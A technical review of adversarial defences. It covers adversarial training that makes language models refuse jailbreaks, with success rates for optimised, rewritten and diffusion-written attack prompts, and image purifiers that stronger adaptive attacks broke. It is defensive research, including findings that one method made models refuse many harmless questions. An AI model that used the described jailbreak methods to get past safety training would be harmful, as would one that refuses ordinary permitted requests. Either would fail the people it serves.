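$$\delta^{*}=\arg\max_{\|\delta_1\|_2,\dots,\|\delta_{|x|}\|_2\le\epsilon}\log p_\theta\big(y\mid \mathcal{E}(x)+\delta\big)$$

Here *x* is a harmful request, *y* is a harmful response to it, and 𝓔(*x*) is the list of embeddings of the request's tokens. Each token's embedding can move by at most ε. PGD finds the perturbation that makes the harmful response most likely. Training then makes a refusal more likely and the harmful response less likely under that perturbation. A second loss on ordinary requests keeps the model useful.

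Latent adversarial training works in much the same way but perturbs the model's internal activations. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), the attack changes the activations to make a harmful completion more likely and a harmless one less likely, and the model learns to give the harmless completion instead of the harmful one.

It isn't obvious why training on perturbed embeddings should help against real attacks, since a perturbed embedding usually corresponds to no actual token. Fu and Wang offer a partial explanation, though only for transformers far simpler than real language models. For simplified transformers that solve linear regression problems, they prove an upper limit on the error under attacks on the input, and this limit falls as the perturbation radius used in training grows.

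Both methods are local in the same way as adversarial training on images, because each search starts from one prompt in a fixed training set. These sets are small; earlier work on refusal training used 500 to 4,500 harmful examples, according to *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026). A translated request may share no tokens with the original, so its embeddings can be far from anything the search reached.

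### Distributional Adversarial Training

Hu and colleagues point out that models trained to resist optimised attacks still fail when someone translates a request or puts it in the past tense. They attribute the remaining risk to two kinds of error. One comes from training prompts that cover the distribution of natural language poorly, and the other from attacks that don't find the worst perturbation of each prompt. They argue that earlier methods reduced only the second.

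Their method, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), addresses both. Let *q* be the distribution of natural prompts and responses, and let *h*(*y*) be 1 if response *y* is harmful. DAT aims at the part of *q* with harmful responses:

$$\tilde q(x,y)=q\big(x,y\mid h(y)=1\big)$$

One can sample from this distribution by drawing a harmful response, then drawing a prompt that might naturally come before it. Most language models generate text from left to right, so they model responses given prompts but not the reverse. A diffusion language model can fill in missing text at any position, so it can keep a response fixed and generate many different prompts for it.

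Hu and colleagues took their harmful behaviours from the training part of HarmBench, a standard collection. For each one, a diffusion model called LLaDA produced 1,000 prompts. They ran every prompt on the model they wanted to defend, scored the answers with an automated judge of harmfulness, and kept the 16 most effective prompts per behaviour, or 1,600 in all. Training then minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{harm}},\;x\sim p^{\text{diff}}(x\mid y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\big\{\log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)-\log p_\theta(y_{\text{refusal}}\mid x+\delta)\big\}\Big]+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{KL}$$

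The outer average is over the generated prompts, and the inner maximum is the embedding attack. The last term penalises changes in the model's behaviour on ordinary conversations.

The two kinds of error are connected. Hu and colleagues put no practical limit on the size of δ, and instead stopped the attack after 20 steps for one model and 40 for the other. With no size limit and a perfect search, a perturbation could turn any prompt into any other of the same length, so they would all have the same worst case and varied prompts would add nothing. Coverage matters here only because the search is too short to get far from its starting point, so a stronger local attack might make some of the generated prompts unnecessary.

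### What the results depend on

The tests used 100 harmful behaviours from another collection, JailbreakBench, and five kinds of attack. Four were an optimised string of text, rewriting by another language model, random changes to the text, and repeated sampling of the unmodified request. The fifth used prompts written by a diffusion model. The table shows the share of behaviours for which an attack succeeded. Hu and colleagues do not report a combined figure for the first four attacks, so the column for those attacks gives the range their separate results allow. The last column is the share of safe but alarming-sounding prompts from the XSTest test that the model answered.

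| Training | Diffusion-written prompts | Other four attacks combined | Any attack | Safe prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3-8B** | | | | |
| No defence | 98% | 99–100% | 100% | 66.0% |
| Continuous adversarial training | 88% | 13–17% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Latent adversarial training | 94% | 15–25% | 94% | 44.4% |
| Circuit breakers | 92% | 56–81% | 94% | 67.2% |
| MixAT | 77% | 4–10% | 77% | 45.6% |
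| Generated prompts, no embedding attack | 23% | 88% | 88% | 53.6% |
| DAT | 32% | 8–18% | 36% | 46.4% |
| **Qwen2.5-14B** | | | | |
| No defence | 99% | 98–100% | 100% | 74.8% |
| Continuous adversarial training | 92% | 14–34% | 93% | 54.4% |
| MixAT | 75% | 5–7% | 75% | 38.8% |
| DAT | 14% | 5–8% | 18% | 46.4% |

(Circuit breakers redirect harmful internal representations, and MixAT trains on text attacks and embedding perturbations together. The circuit-breaker model had XSTest prompts in its training data, so its last figure isn't comparable.)

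DAT has by far the lowest attack success rate when a success by any of the attacks counts. However, almost all of its lead over continuous adversarial training and MixAT comes from the prompts written by a diffusion model. On the other four attacks, DAT is about level with MixAT on both models, and with continuous adversarial training on Llama. The test behaviours were not in DAT's training data, so the model had not simply memorised the answers, but its training prompts came from the same kind of generator as the diffusion-written attack.

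Some evidence suggests that these prompts expose a real weakness rather than a quirk of one generator. Prompts written by a diffusion model that worked on Llama-3-8B also worked on five other models more often than prompts from two other kinds of attack did, and they were more varied. Hu and colleagues call such prompts data-specific, because their effect should depend on patterns in natural text that many models have learned. But Hu and colleagues did not test past-tense or translated requests, the two failures that motivated the method.

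Training on the generated prompts without the embedding attack left Llama open to random text changes, which succeeded on 88% of behaviours. Adding the embedding attack to training reduced this to 0%. Similarly, on-manifold examples alone did not protect image classifiers from pixel attacks. But adding the embedding attack also raised the success rate of diffusion-written prompts from 23% to 32%.

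In another ablation, raising the number of generated prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16 lowered the success rate of diffusion-written prompts on Llama from 54% to 22%, while the share of safe prompts answered stayed around 40%. This supports the idea that coverage matters, at least for this attack.

Hu and colleagues also compared a model trained on the 16 most effective prompts with one trained on the 16 least effective, adjusting the two models to answer safe prompts equally often. The diffusion-written attack failed on 78% of behaviours against the first model and 39% against the second. They conclude that the generator must capture natural harmful prompts faithfully. But the ranking measured how well a prompt worked on the target model, not how natural it was. The worst prompts may often have failed because they didn't ask for anything harmful, in which case training on them would teach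 the model little.

DAT barely reduced general knowledge. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, went from 63.8% to 63.9% for Llama and from 78.9% to 77.3% for Qwen. The main drawback was refusal of safe requests. Qwen answered 74.8% of the XSTest prompts before DAT and 46.4% afterward.

### How informative is the bound?

Hu and colleagues also give a theorem to justify training on generated prompts. It assumes that the worst-case loss always lies between −*M* and *M*, and that

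$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\tilde q(y)}\Big[\mathrm{TV}\big(q(\cdot\mid y),\,p^{\text{diff}}(\cdot\mid y)\big)\Big]\le\varepsilon$$

Here ε measures the generator's error and has nothing to do with the size of a perturbation. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of prompts. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The theorem then states that

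$$|R_{\text{pop}}-R_{\text{diff}}|\le 2M\varepsilon$$

where $R_{\text{pop}}$ is the population robust risk and $R_{\text{diff}}$ is the risk on prompts from the generator. The proof is short. Both risks average over the same harmful responses, so they differ only in the prompts. For each response, replacing one distribution of prompts with another can change the average of a quantity between −*M* and *M* by at most 2*M* times the distance between the distributions.

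Both risks lie between −*M* and *M*, so they can never differ by more than 2*M*, and the bound is informative only if ε is well below 1. If the loss is 1 when an attack succeeds and 0 when it fails, the gap is at most ε. Guaranteeing that a measured success rate is within five percentage points of the true one would then require an ε of at most 0.05.

A text generator would have to be extremely accurate to achieve this, because small errors accumulate from token to token. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026), which follows the same design, uses prompts of 64 tokens. If, at each token, the generator can't produce the continuations that make up 1% of natural text, it can produce only 0.99⁶⁴, or 53%, of natural prompts of that length, so ε is at least 0.47. To keep ε below 0.05, the missing share would have to be under 0.1% per token.

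Nobody can currently check whether a generator is that good, because the true distribution of prompts for a given harmful response is unknown, and a collection of real text will rarely contain the same response after many different prompts. The generated prompts are diverse and work on several models, which is encouraging but doesn't measure ε.

DAT's loss is also unbounded, because it is a difference of two log-likelihoods, and a log-likelihood falls towards minus infinity as a response becomes less likely. Hu and colleagues say that clipping the loss would enforce a limit, but they trained without the original method's loss thresholds because removing them improved robustness. Akhondzadeh and colleagues found that in the released Qwen model, the log-likelihood of harmful answers had fallen by an average of 106 per token, or about 1,700 over the first 16 tokens. They measured this without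 an embedding attack, so it isn't an estimate of *M*, but an *M* of that size would make the bound useless for any realistic ε.

The paper also defines the population risk inconsistently. The main text defines it over *q*, the distribution of all prompts and responses, while the proof defines it over $\tilde q$, which includes only harmful responses. The proof therefore does not cover the risk stated in the theorem. Even the narrower risk is an average over natural prompts, so a prompt translated into a rarely used language has very little weight in it, although an attacker can use such a translation every time.

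Finally, the theorem applies to the full distribution of prompts the generator produces, but DAT trained on only the best 16 of every 1,000. Keeping the top 1.6% of a distribution moves it a total variation distance of about 0.98 from the original. If the generator matched natural language closely, the filtered prompts would therefore be very far from it. The theorem therefore doesn't explain DAT's results, though filtering may well be the right choice, since it works like a search for hard examples and the results improved.

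### Later tests of the method

In October 2026, Akhondzadeh and colleagues re-tested the DAT models that Hu and colleagues had released, using the same 100 behaviours.

| Attack | Llama, original test | Llama, re-test | Qwen, original test | Qwen, re-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting by another model | 8% | 38% | 0% | 35% |
| Diffusion-written prompts | 32% | 15% | 14% | 11% |
| Any attack | 36% | 47% | 18% | 44% |

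They attribute the difference to their version of the rewriting attack, which was much more successful. DAT's original scores were therefore too favourable, especially for Qwen. But the re-test is also better evidence for DAT than the original comparison. On Llama, the rewriting attack succeeded on 56% of behaviours against latent adversarial training and 48% against circuit breakers, so DAT also did better than both against an attack unrelated to its training data. The re-test did not include DAT's closest competitors, continuous adversarial training and MixAT.

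Akhondzadeh and colleagues also found that DAT had made the models' refusals almost uniform. When they sampled 100,000 answers to harmful requests from the Qwen model, 99.66% were the same sentence. Both models also refused many harmless requests. Qwen refused 76% of safe questions about definitions and 56% of those about historical events, while the undefended model refused none of either. Some of the robustness may therefore come from refusing more often in general, rather than from recognizing harmful requests better.

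Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, come closer to testing the failures that motivated DAT. They trained several defences on three models and scored the average harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 100.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Optimised text | Other languages | Requests disguised as code |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 49.94 | 15.78 | 23.34 |
| Latent adversarial training | 6.90 | 6.42 | 19.87 |
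| DAT | 4.01 | 6.03 | 19.42 |
| Target-free training | 1.32 | 3.66 | 6.33 |

DAT was only 0.39 points better than latent adversarial training for other languages, and 0.09 points better on Llama. Its advantage should have been large if it had closed the gap in coverage. Neither method helped much against requests disguised as code. Chen and colleagues trained these versions of DAT themselves, so it might have done better with different settings. In this comparison, DAT refused 15.35% of harmless requests, while latent adversarial training refused 21.51%.

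### Varying something other than the prompt

Chen and colleagues attribute DAT's weakness to its targets, because each search pushes the model towards one fixed harmful response even though the prompts vary. Their target-free method learns 64 directions for shifting the activations of an early layer, chosen to cause large and different changes in a later layer. The directions led to different kinds of harmful answer, such as role-play, code and other languages. In an ablation, 64 varied directions worked as well as all 512 that they had learned, and much better than a single one. The variety of the directions therefore seems to matter more than their number. Chen and colleagues acknowledge, however, that adding directions to activations still explores only the local neighbourhood.

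In *Steering Beyond the Support*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) show that a defence trained on known attacks can generalise poorly to new ones. They took an existing method that corrects a model's activations while it runs, and trained it on one kind of jailbreak. The average harmfulness score on five unseen kinds was 32.3. When they trained it on three kinds, the score on the remaining three was still 29.6. Their own method simulates jailbroken activations without any examples of jailbreaks, and most attacks against it succeeded less than 5% of the time. As training went on, the simulated activations covered more of those that real attacks produce, and robustness also rose. This fits the coverage explanation, but both could have risen just because training continued.

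Akhondzadeh and colleagues vary the response instead. Their method lets the model answer under attack, then trains it at every token to match what it would have written after the original request. DAT trains the model on fixed refusals and harmful answers, and they prove that this can leave the model's behaviour undetermined when a response begins any other way. The proof assumes that a model can behave independently after each opening, but real networks generalise from one case to another.

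At least one attack still succeeded on 14% of behaviours for Qwen and 8% for Llama, compared with 44% and 47% for DAT. On Qwen, part of this gain may come from the model refusing more often, since it answered only 31.2% of safe prompts, compared with 50.0% for DAT. Llama answered about as many safe prompts as it did with DAT (44.0% and 42.4%), so that improvement is more convincing. However, the training included all the main kinds of attack used in the test, and DAT's training did not.

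*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) also applies distributionally robust optimisation to language models. It keeps the embedding attack but gives more weight to the examples with the highest losses. Adding this weighting to continuous adversarial training lowered the average success rate of four attacks on Mistral-7B from 10.0% to 5.6%. The method measures the distance between distributions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is infinite for any distribution that includes a prompt outside the training set. It can therefore only reweight the prompts it already has, and cannot add a translation missing from the training data.

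## Can inputs be moved back towards natural data before they are classified?

Most of the methods so far use the shape of the data to train a better model. Purification uses it at test time, altering each image to bring it closer to natural data before it is classified. ATLD's correction step was one version of this. If an attack has pushed an image off the manifold, moving it back should undo the attack's effect.

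Purifying inputs is attractive because a purifier can be added in front of an existing classifier without retraining the classifier. The purifier also learns only from natural images, so unlike adversarial training, it doesn't assume a particular attack. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) reports that a CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ∞ perturbations had a robust accuracy of 49.0% against those, but 19.2% against ℓ2 perturbations and 4.8% against slight warping of the image.

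### Finding the nearest generated image

Defense-GAN, an early purifier, uses a GAN trained on natural images. Jalal and colleagues describe the general procedure:

1. Use gradient descent on a latent code *z* to bring the generated image *G*(*z*) as close as possible to the input.
2. If even the closest image found is far from the input, reject the input as unnatural.
3. Otherwise, classify the generated image instead of the input.

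Attackers can't easily follow gradients through the search in the first step, so the defence looked strong. Its reported accuracy on MNIST was 96%, and an earlier attack had reduced this only to 55%. With the same limit on perturbations, Jalal and colleagues reduced accuracy to 3%, or 5% with the settings that Defense-GAN's creators recommended.

Their attack searches for misclassified images among those the generator can produce. Projecting such an image onto the generator's range leaves it almost unchanged, so the defence has nothing to remove. However, the attack's distance limit, as Jalal and colleagues write it, allows an ℓ2 distance of about 4, compared with 1.5 in their training experiments, so some digits may have visibly changed.

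A later purifier, Defense-VAE, replaces the slow search with an encoder and a decoder. In *MAD-VAE*, Morlock and Wang (2020) tried to improve it by keeping the classes apart in its latent space. Accuracy against standard attacks, which seem to have targeted only the classifier, rose from 96–98% to 98–99%. But separating the classes didn't help against the latent-space attack of Jalal and colleagues, which takes the purifier into account: the original Defense-VAE scored 44.4% and the three modified versions 38.6–43.5%.

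### Adding noise, then removing it

DiffPure, the method of Nie and colleagues, uses a diffusion model. It first mixes the input $x_a$ with random noise *z*:

$$x(t^*)=\sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\;x_a+\sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\;z$$

The diffusion time *t*\* sets the amount of noise. As *t*\* rises from 0 to 1, α falls from 1 to almost 0. For CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues mostly used *t*\* = 0.1, where α is about 0.9. The standard deviation of the noise is then about five times the largest change the attacker can make to any pixel value. The diffusion model removes this noise in 100 small steps, and the classifier labels the result.

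With too little noise, the attacked image still differs from the noisy natural images the diffusion model was trained on, so the model may leave much of the perturbation in place. Too much noise erases the information that identifies the class. In the example of two circles with radii 1 and 3, adding moderate noise and then denoising would return a point at radius 1.06 to the inner circle. Noise as large as the gap between the circles could move the point to the outer circle, and denoising would then produce a natural point of the wrong class.

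Nie and colleagues prove a result about each side of this trade-off. As the noise increases, the distributions of natural and attacked images become more alike. But the limit they can prove on the distance between the purified image $\hat{x}$ and the original *x* also grows:

$$\|\hat{x}-x\|_2\;\le\;\|\delta\|_2+\sqrt{e^{2\gamma}-1}\;C+\gamma\,C_s$$

δ is the attacker's perturbation, γ increases with *t*\*, and *C* and $C_s$ don't depend on *t*\*. The right-hand side is never smaller than the perturbation's length, so the bound can't show that purification brings an image closer to the original. The bound is also very loose. For CIFAR-10 at *t*\* = 0.1, with pixel values from −1 to 1, the middle term alone is more than 26, while the perturbation's length is at most 3.5.

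In experiments, accuracy on unaltered images fell steadily as the noise increased, while robust accuracy rose and then fell. Robust accuracy peaked at *t*\* = 0.075 for ℓ∞ attacks, 0.1 for ℓ2 attacks and 0.15 for warping. The best setting therefore depends on the attack, which weakens the claim that the defence works without assuming a particular attack.

Nie and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, compared with 65.24% for the best adversarially trained network with the same architecture and no outside data.

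### Nine test-time defences under stronger attacks

Croce and colleagues re-tested nine defences that adapt at test time, including ATLD but not DiffPure, which was too new. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 for five of the other eight. The score-based purifier, which is closely related to DiffPure, repeatedly moves an image in the direction that a network estimates will make it more natural.

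| Defence | Reported | Re-tested | Classifier alone | Time to classify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score-based purifier | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |
| Purifier with a self-supervised objective | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Purifier that uses a collection of other images | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Purifier with a hand-crafted objective | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Differential-equation layer inside the classifier | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |

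All nine defences were less robust than reported, and none clearly improved on a good classifier that doesn't adapt. Four of them made an already robust classifier slightly weaker. The score-based purifier raised an undefended classifier's accuracy under attack from 0% to 33.7%, so moving images towards natural data can help. But that is still about ten points below the accuracy of the adversarially trained Mądry network under AutoAttack.

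### Diffusion purification since 2023

To attack DiffPure properly, an attacker needs the gradients, which measure how each pixel affects the classifier's answer after 100 denoising steps. Storing every intermediate result takes too much memory, so Nie and colleagues estimated the gradients by solving a second equation, which introduces numerical errors. The noise also changes on every run, so an attacker has to average over many runs.

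Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, instead calculated gradients through a shortened version of the denoising process. With PGD, this lowered DiffPure's accuracy from 74.38% to 46.84%. AutoAttack, the standard test for ordinary classifiers, was weaker here and left accuracy at 63.60%.

They also tested GDMP, a diffusion purifier that keeps pulling its output towards the input to preserve the picture's content. Its accuracy fell from 75.59% to 24.06%, and removing the pull raised it to 38.44%. The pull probably helps preserve the perturbation along with the content.

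Later tests of DiffPure gave similar figures when they counted one purified copy of each image. *ADBM* (2024), which proposes a rival purifier, measured 45.83% for DiffPure. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, corrected errors in earlier gradient calculations and also changed how they counted successes. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, computed exact gradients by recalculating intermediate results instead of storing them.

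| Test of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 | What decides the answer | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | One purified copy | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | One purified copy | 46.84% |
| Kassis and colleagues | All ten copies must be right | 17.19% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Majority of ten copies | 39.45% |
| Du and colleagues | One purified copy | 45.69% |
| Du and colleagues | Average over 50 copies | 42.75% |

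Kassis and colleagues used a larger classifier than the others. The 17.19% figure is relevant when an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly, a risk that Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) also raised in *DiffHammer*. If each purified copy independently had a 10% chance of being misclassified, there would be a 65% chance of at least one error in ten copies. A majority vote largely removes this problem, so 39.45% is the fairer figure for a defender who can purify and classify ten copies of each image.

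On these figures, diffusion purification with an ordinary classifier is about as robust as the Mądry network, and roughly 30 points behind the best adversarially trained networks. Many of those networks also use diffusion models, but to generate training images. So far, diffusion models have been much more useful for that than for cleaning images at test time.

Combining purification with adversarial training doesn't clearly help. Nie and colleagues found that DiffPure made an adversarially trained classifier more robust, but Lee and Kim found the reverse when they attacked with better gradients. The robust accuracy of a classifier adversarially trained on generated images was 69.03% without purification, 58.24% with moderate noise and denoising, and 52.97% with more.

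Purification has also protected less well against unfamiliar attacks than hoped. Kassis and colleagues tried smooth changes spread over many neighbouring pixels, limiting them by a measure of visual similarity instead of by the size of the pixel changes. DiffPure's accuracy fell to about 3% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on ImageNet, even with a majority vote. Accuracy was also only 0.78% with an adversarially trained classifier, so the results don't favour adversarial training.

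Some newer purifiers are now evaluated with the stricter tests. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) accepts that AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of diffusion defences, and evaluates its own method with exact gradients and 200 steps of PGD. MimicDiffusion, which generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance, shows why these tests are needed. Its reported accuracy of 92.67% fell to 25.78% under a majority vote when Kassis and colleagues included the gradients that pass through the guidance.

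### Where the robustness comes from

Purification does not generally bring attacked images closer to the originals. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) found that the average ℓ2 distance between attacked CIFAR-10 images and their originals rose from 1.08 to 3.64 after purification. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) likewise finds that purifiers mostly suppress or redirect perturbations and rarely restore the clean image.

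Much of the measured robustness comes from randomness. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) showed this by comparing two purifiers, one that uses random numbers both to add noise and to remove it, and one that uses them only to add it. Against an attacker who knew the added noise in advance, the second purifier lost almost all its robustness, while the first kept much of its robustness until the attacker also knew the random numbers used in denoising. If the added noise removed the perturbation, the two should have done about equally well when the attacker knew only that noise.

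According to Liu and Wei, DiffPure's robust accuracy is only 16.8% when the attacker knows all the random numbers. This suggests that the diffusion model removes much less of the perturbation than ordinary tests imply. It isn't a realistic estimate of security, though, because a defender can keep the random numbers secret.

Some purification remains even with the random numbers fixed. Liu and Wei found that it shrank a small cloud of images around an original from a radius of 1.00 to 0.24. Their analysis indicates that the diffusion model compresses off-manifold changes and largely preserves on-manifold ones, as the theory of purification predicts. But random changes are almost entirely off-manifold, so the average shrinkage is little evidence of how much the model shrinks changes in the directions an attacker would choose. An attacker can look for changes that the purifier preserves, much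 as the attack on Defense-GAN did.

Kassis and colleagues go further and argue that an attack with accurate gradients makes the diffusion model itself produce adversarial images. Their theorem shows that such an attack optimises the whole purification process. An attack on a perfect purifier would do the same and still fail, so the case against DiffPure depends on the measurements rather than the theorem.

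### Cost and the defenders' replies

Nie and colleagues acknowledge that DiffPure is too slow for real-time use. It runs the diffusion model 100 times per CIFAR-10 image, and a majority vote over ten purified copies would need 1,000 runs. Testing such defences also takes a lot of computation: *Keep It Real* (2025) reports that an attack on a diffusion purifier took two days on two high-end processors, although the purifier used only nine denoising steps.

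The defence can probably run with less computation. *ADBM* tested a version of DiffPure that adds no new randomness while denoising. Cutting the number of denoising steps from 100 to one barely changed its robust accuracy (41.21% to 41.41%) and lowered its accuracy on unaltered images only from 93.50% to 91.80%. The version that does add randomness needed many more steps, since its accuracy on unaltered images was only 17.58% with one.

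Lee and Kim improved the defence by purifying each image eight times, with little noise at first and more later. This raised robust accuracy to 55.82% on CIFAR-10, still about ten points below the best adversarially trained network in their comparison. On ImageNet, their method scored 42.15%, compared with 39.11% for the best adversarially trained network. That lead is less certain because the ImageNet attack used 20 steps, while the CIFAR-10 attack used 200.

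Liu and colleagues instead train the diffusion model on perturbations designed to fool a classifier, and report consistent improvements. However, their purifier learns from particular attacks, and avoiding this was part of purification's original appeal.

Certified versions avoid the dispute over attacks by proving a minimum level of robustness. Liu and Wei describe work by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues that combines a diffusion model with randomised smoothing. The system adds fresh noise to many copies of an image, denoises and classifies each one, and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a share *p* of all possible noisy copies would receive that answer, no ℓ2 perturbation shorter than

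$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change it. This holds however poor the diffusion model is, but a better one makes *p* larger and so extends the guarantee.

The guaranteed distances are small compared with the usual attack limit. With σ = 0.25 on pixel values from 0 to 1, and *p* = 99%, the guarantee covers changes up to a distance of 0.58. An attacker who changes every CIFAR-10 value by 8/255 moves the image a distance of 1.74. Kassis and colleagues add that certification takes thousands of noisy copies per image, and that changes too large for the guarantee can still be imperceptible.

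## How can one tell whether manifold information helped?

A defence that uses a model of natural data can score well for reasons unrelated to that model. The attack may be too weak, the network may have had more training than the networks it is compared with, or the test perturbations may closely resemble those used in training. Evaluating such a defence therefore requires checking whether the network is really more robust, whether manifold information caused the gain, and whether the gain extends to perturbations that training did not use.

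### Is the model more robust?

AutoAttack works well on ordinary networks, which compute an answer in one fixed pass. Croce and colleagues explain that RobustBench keeps its scores reliable by excluding networks that have zero gradients, behave randomly or run an optimisation while classifying. Most purifiers and ATLD meet at least one of these criteria for exclusion.

Optimisation at test time makes a defence harder to attack, because gradients can vanish or explode as they pass back through dozens of steps, and some steps have no useful gradient. Researchers often avoid this problem by attacking the classifier alone and then testing the resulting images on the full defence. But by default, AutoAttack returns the original image when its attack fails or when the classifier already misclassifies the image. If the classifier is fairly robust, most of the "attacked" images are therefore unaltered.

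Croce and colleagues measured this effect on the defence that adds a differential-equation layer to a classifier. The classifier alone had a robust accuracy of 53.9%. The full defence had 60.9% on images transferred from AutoAttack, an apparent gain of seven points. When they transferred perturbations that raised the loss on every image, including those that had not fooled the classifier, its accuracy fell to 52.2%.

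Their recommendations for testing such defences come from failures like this one:

- Transfer attacks from the classifier alone, and from other networks, keeping the perturbations that failed.
- Try attacks that use only the network's scores or only its predicted label, and check that the full defence does better against them than the classifier alone.
- Run strong gradient attacks, with several losses and many starting points, on the whole defence.
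- Where gradients fail, replace the difficult step with a simple approximation when computing them, for example by pretending that a purifier returns its input unchanged.
- If the defence is random, average the gradients over many runs or fix the random numbers.
- Design an attack for the particular defence, and expect it to do more damage than the standard ones.

AID-purifier, another of the nine defences they tested, shows why more than one of these checks is needed. Like ATLD, it trains a discriminator to recognise perturbed images, then changes each input to look less perturbed. The table gives robust accuracy on 1,000 images, with perturbations of up to 8/255 for the first two datasets and 12/255 for SVHN.

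| Dataset | Classifier alone | With purifier, transferred attack | With purifier, direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 49.3% | 56.0% | 43.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.3% | 32.3% | 18.2% |
| SVHN | 10.5% | 62.0% | 29.1% |

Under the transferred attack, the purifier appears to help on all three datasets, but the direct attack shows that it hurts on two. It helps on the third, SVHN, but the classifier there was unusually weak to begin with. Croce and colleagues note that standard adversarial training can reach more than 40% on SVHN without a purifier.

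Another defence uses the manifold more explicitly. It assumes that natural images produce activations near a low-dimensional surface, and it corrects each layer's activations by moving them towards that surface. Its creators argued that an adaptive attack was infeasible because the gradients were too hard to calculate. Croce and colleagues approximated the gradients by treating the corrections as fixed numbers. At a perturbation size of 2/255, this reduced accuracy from 34.5% to 9.5%, and a stronger version of PGD reduced it to 5.6%.

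Sometimes one can tell by reasoning about the defence. The purifier with a hand-crafted objective changes each image to make the classifier more confident in whatever label it already predicts. This can't correct a wrong label, so apart from rounding errors, the defence is exactly as robust as the classifier alone. It looked better in its original evaluation because high confidence everywhere leaves little gradient for gradient attacks to use. An attack that used only the predicted label worked equally well with and without the purifier.

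Another warning sign in a table of results is a stronger attack that does less damage than a weaker one. In the original evaluation of the self-supervised purifier, a single-step attack often did more damage than one with many steps. Croce and colleagues averaged the gradients over all the intermediate images that this purifier produces, ran 1,000 steps, and cut its accuracy to 3.7%. Another check is to raise the limit on how much the attacker can change each pixel. At half the pixel range, an attacker can make every image the same grey, so if a network still scores well above chance, the attack has failed.

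### Did manifold information cause the gain?

Suppose a method passes these tests and beats ordinary adversarial training by three points. The gain could come from using the shape of the data, but several other differences between the two methods could explain it.

The most obvious differences are in data, network size and computation. Wang and colleagues showed that generated images alone can raise robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about ten points. A method that perturbs a generator's latent codes therefore needs to beat ordinary adversarial training on images from the *same* generator, not just ordinary training on the original photographs. The generator also shouldn't have been trained on outside data that the rival method lacks, a condition Gowal and colleagues met.

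Researchers who choose the best of many proportions of generated images for the new method should put the same effort into tuning the old one. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), for example, varied the share of generated images in each training batch from none to all, on CIFAR-100 and SVHN.

Small gains may also be due to chance. In the experiments of Gowal and colleagues, robust accuracy varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.39 points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of about 0.55 points, so a gap of less than roughly 1.1 points is weak evidence of a real improvement. Lau and colleagues gained only 0.23 points by adding a normalising flow to TRADES.

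Even with all of this equal, the method's machinery might help without the information it carries. A perturbation along the manifold is also simply an extra perturbation, and a penalty for leaving the manifold is also a restraint on training. The way to separate them is to keep the machinery and scramble the information. Some possible versions are:

- If a method perturbs images along 20 directions estimated from the data, the scrambled version uses 20 random directions and the same perturbation size.
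- If it penalises distance from what a generator can produce, the scrambled version penalises distance from the class average.
- If it starts each latent search from an image's own code, the scrambled version starts from the code of another image in the same class.

The difference between the true and scrambled versions is the part of the gain due to manifold information. If both versions beat ordinary training by three points, manifold information contributed nothing.

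Some published studies contain parts of this design:

| Study | What it compared | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Better and worse generated images, with the same network and number of training steps | Which property of the better images helped |
| Gowal and colleagues | A million images from each of five sources | How much structure the crudest source retained |
| Croce and colleagues | Each test-time defence and its classifier alone | Whether a purifier without a model of the data would do as well |
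| Lin and colleagues | Pixel attacks, latent attacks and both, on a known manifold | Whether any second adversarial example per image would help as much |
| MCAT | The manifold penalty and the equal angles, separately and together | Whether a pull towards the class average would do the same |
| Hu and colleagues | Training on the most and least effective prompts, with equal rates of answering safe requests | Whether the effective prompts were also the more natural ones |

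The Gaussian images of Gowal and colleagues come closest to a scrambled signal. They helped far less than images from a diffusion model, which suggests that most of the diffusion model's benefit depended on what its images looked like. But the Gaussian images still had the correlations between neighbouring pixels of real images, so they are better described as coming from a crude model of the data than from no model.

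Applying a purifier to a dataset it wasn't trained on shows what happens when a defence uses the wrong manifold. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) reports that using a purifier whose generative model was trained on CIFAR-10 on CIFAR-100 images greatly reduces both ordinary and robust accuracy. The purifier therefore depends on its training data. But this doesn't show that the right manifold provides robustness, because a purifier that turns unfamiliar objects into familiar ones would lower both accuracies anyway. A clearer test would compare two generative models that preserve unaltered images equally well.

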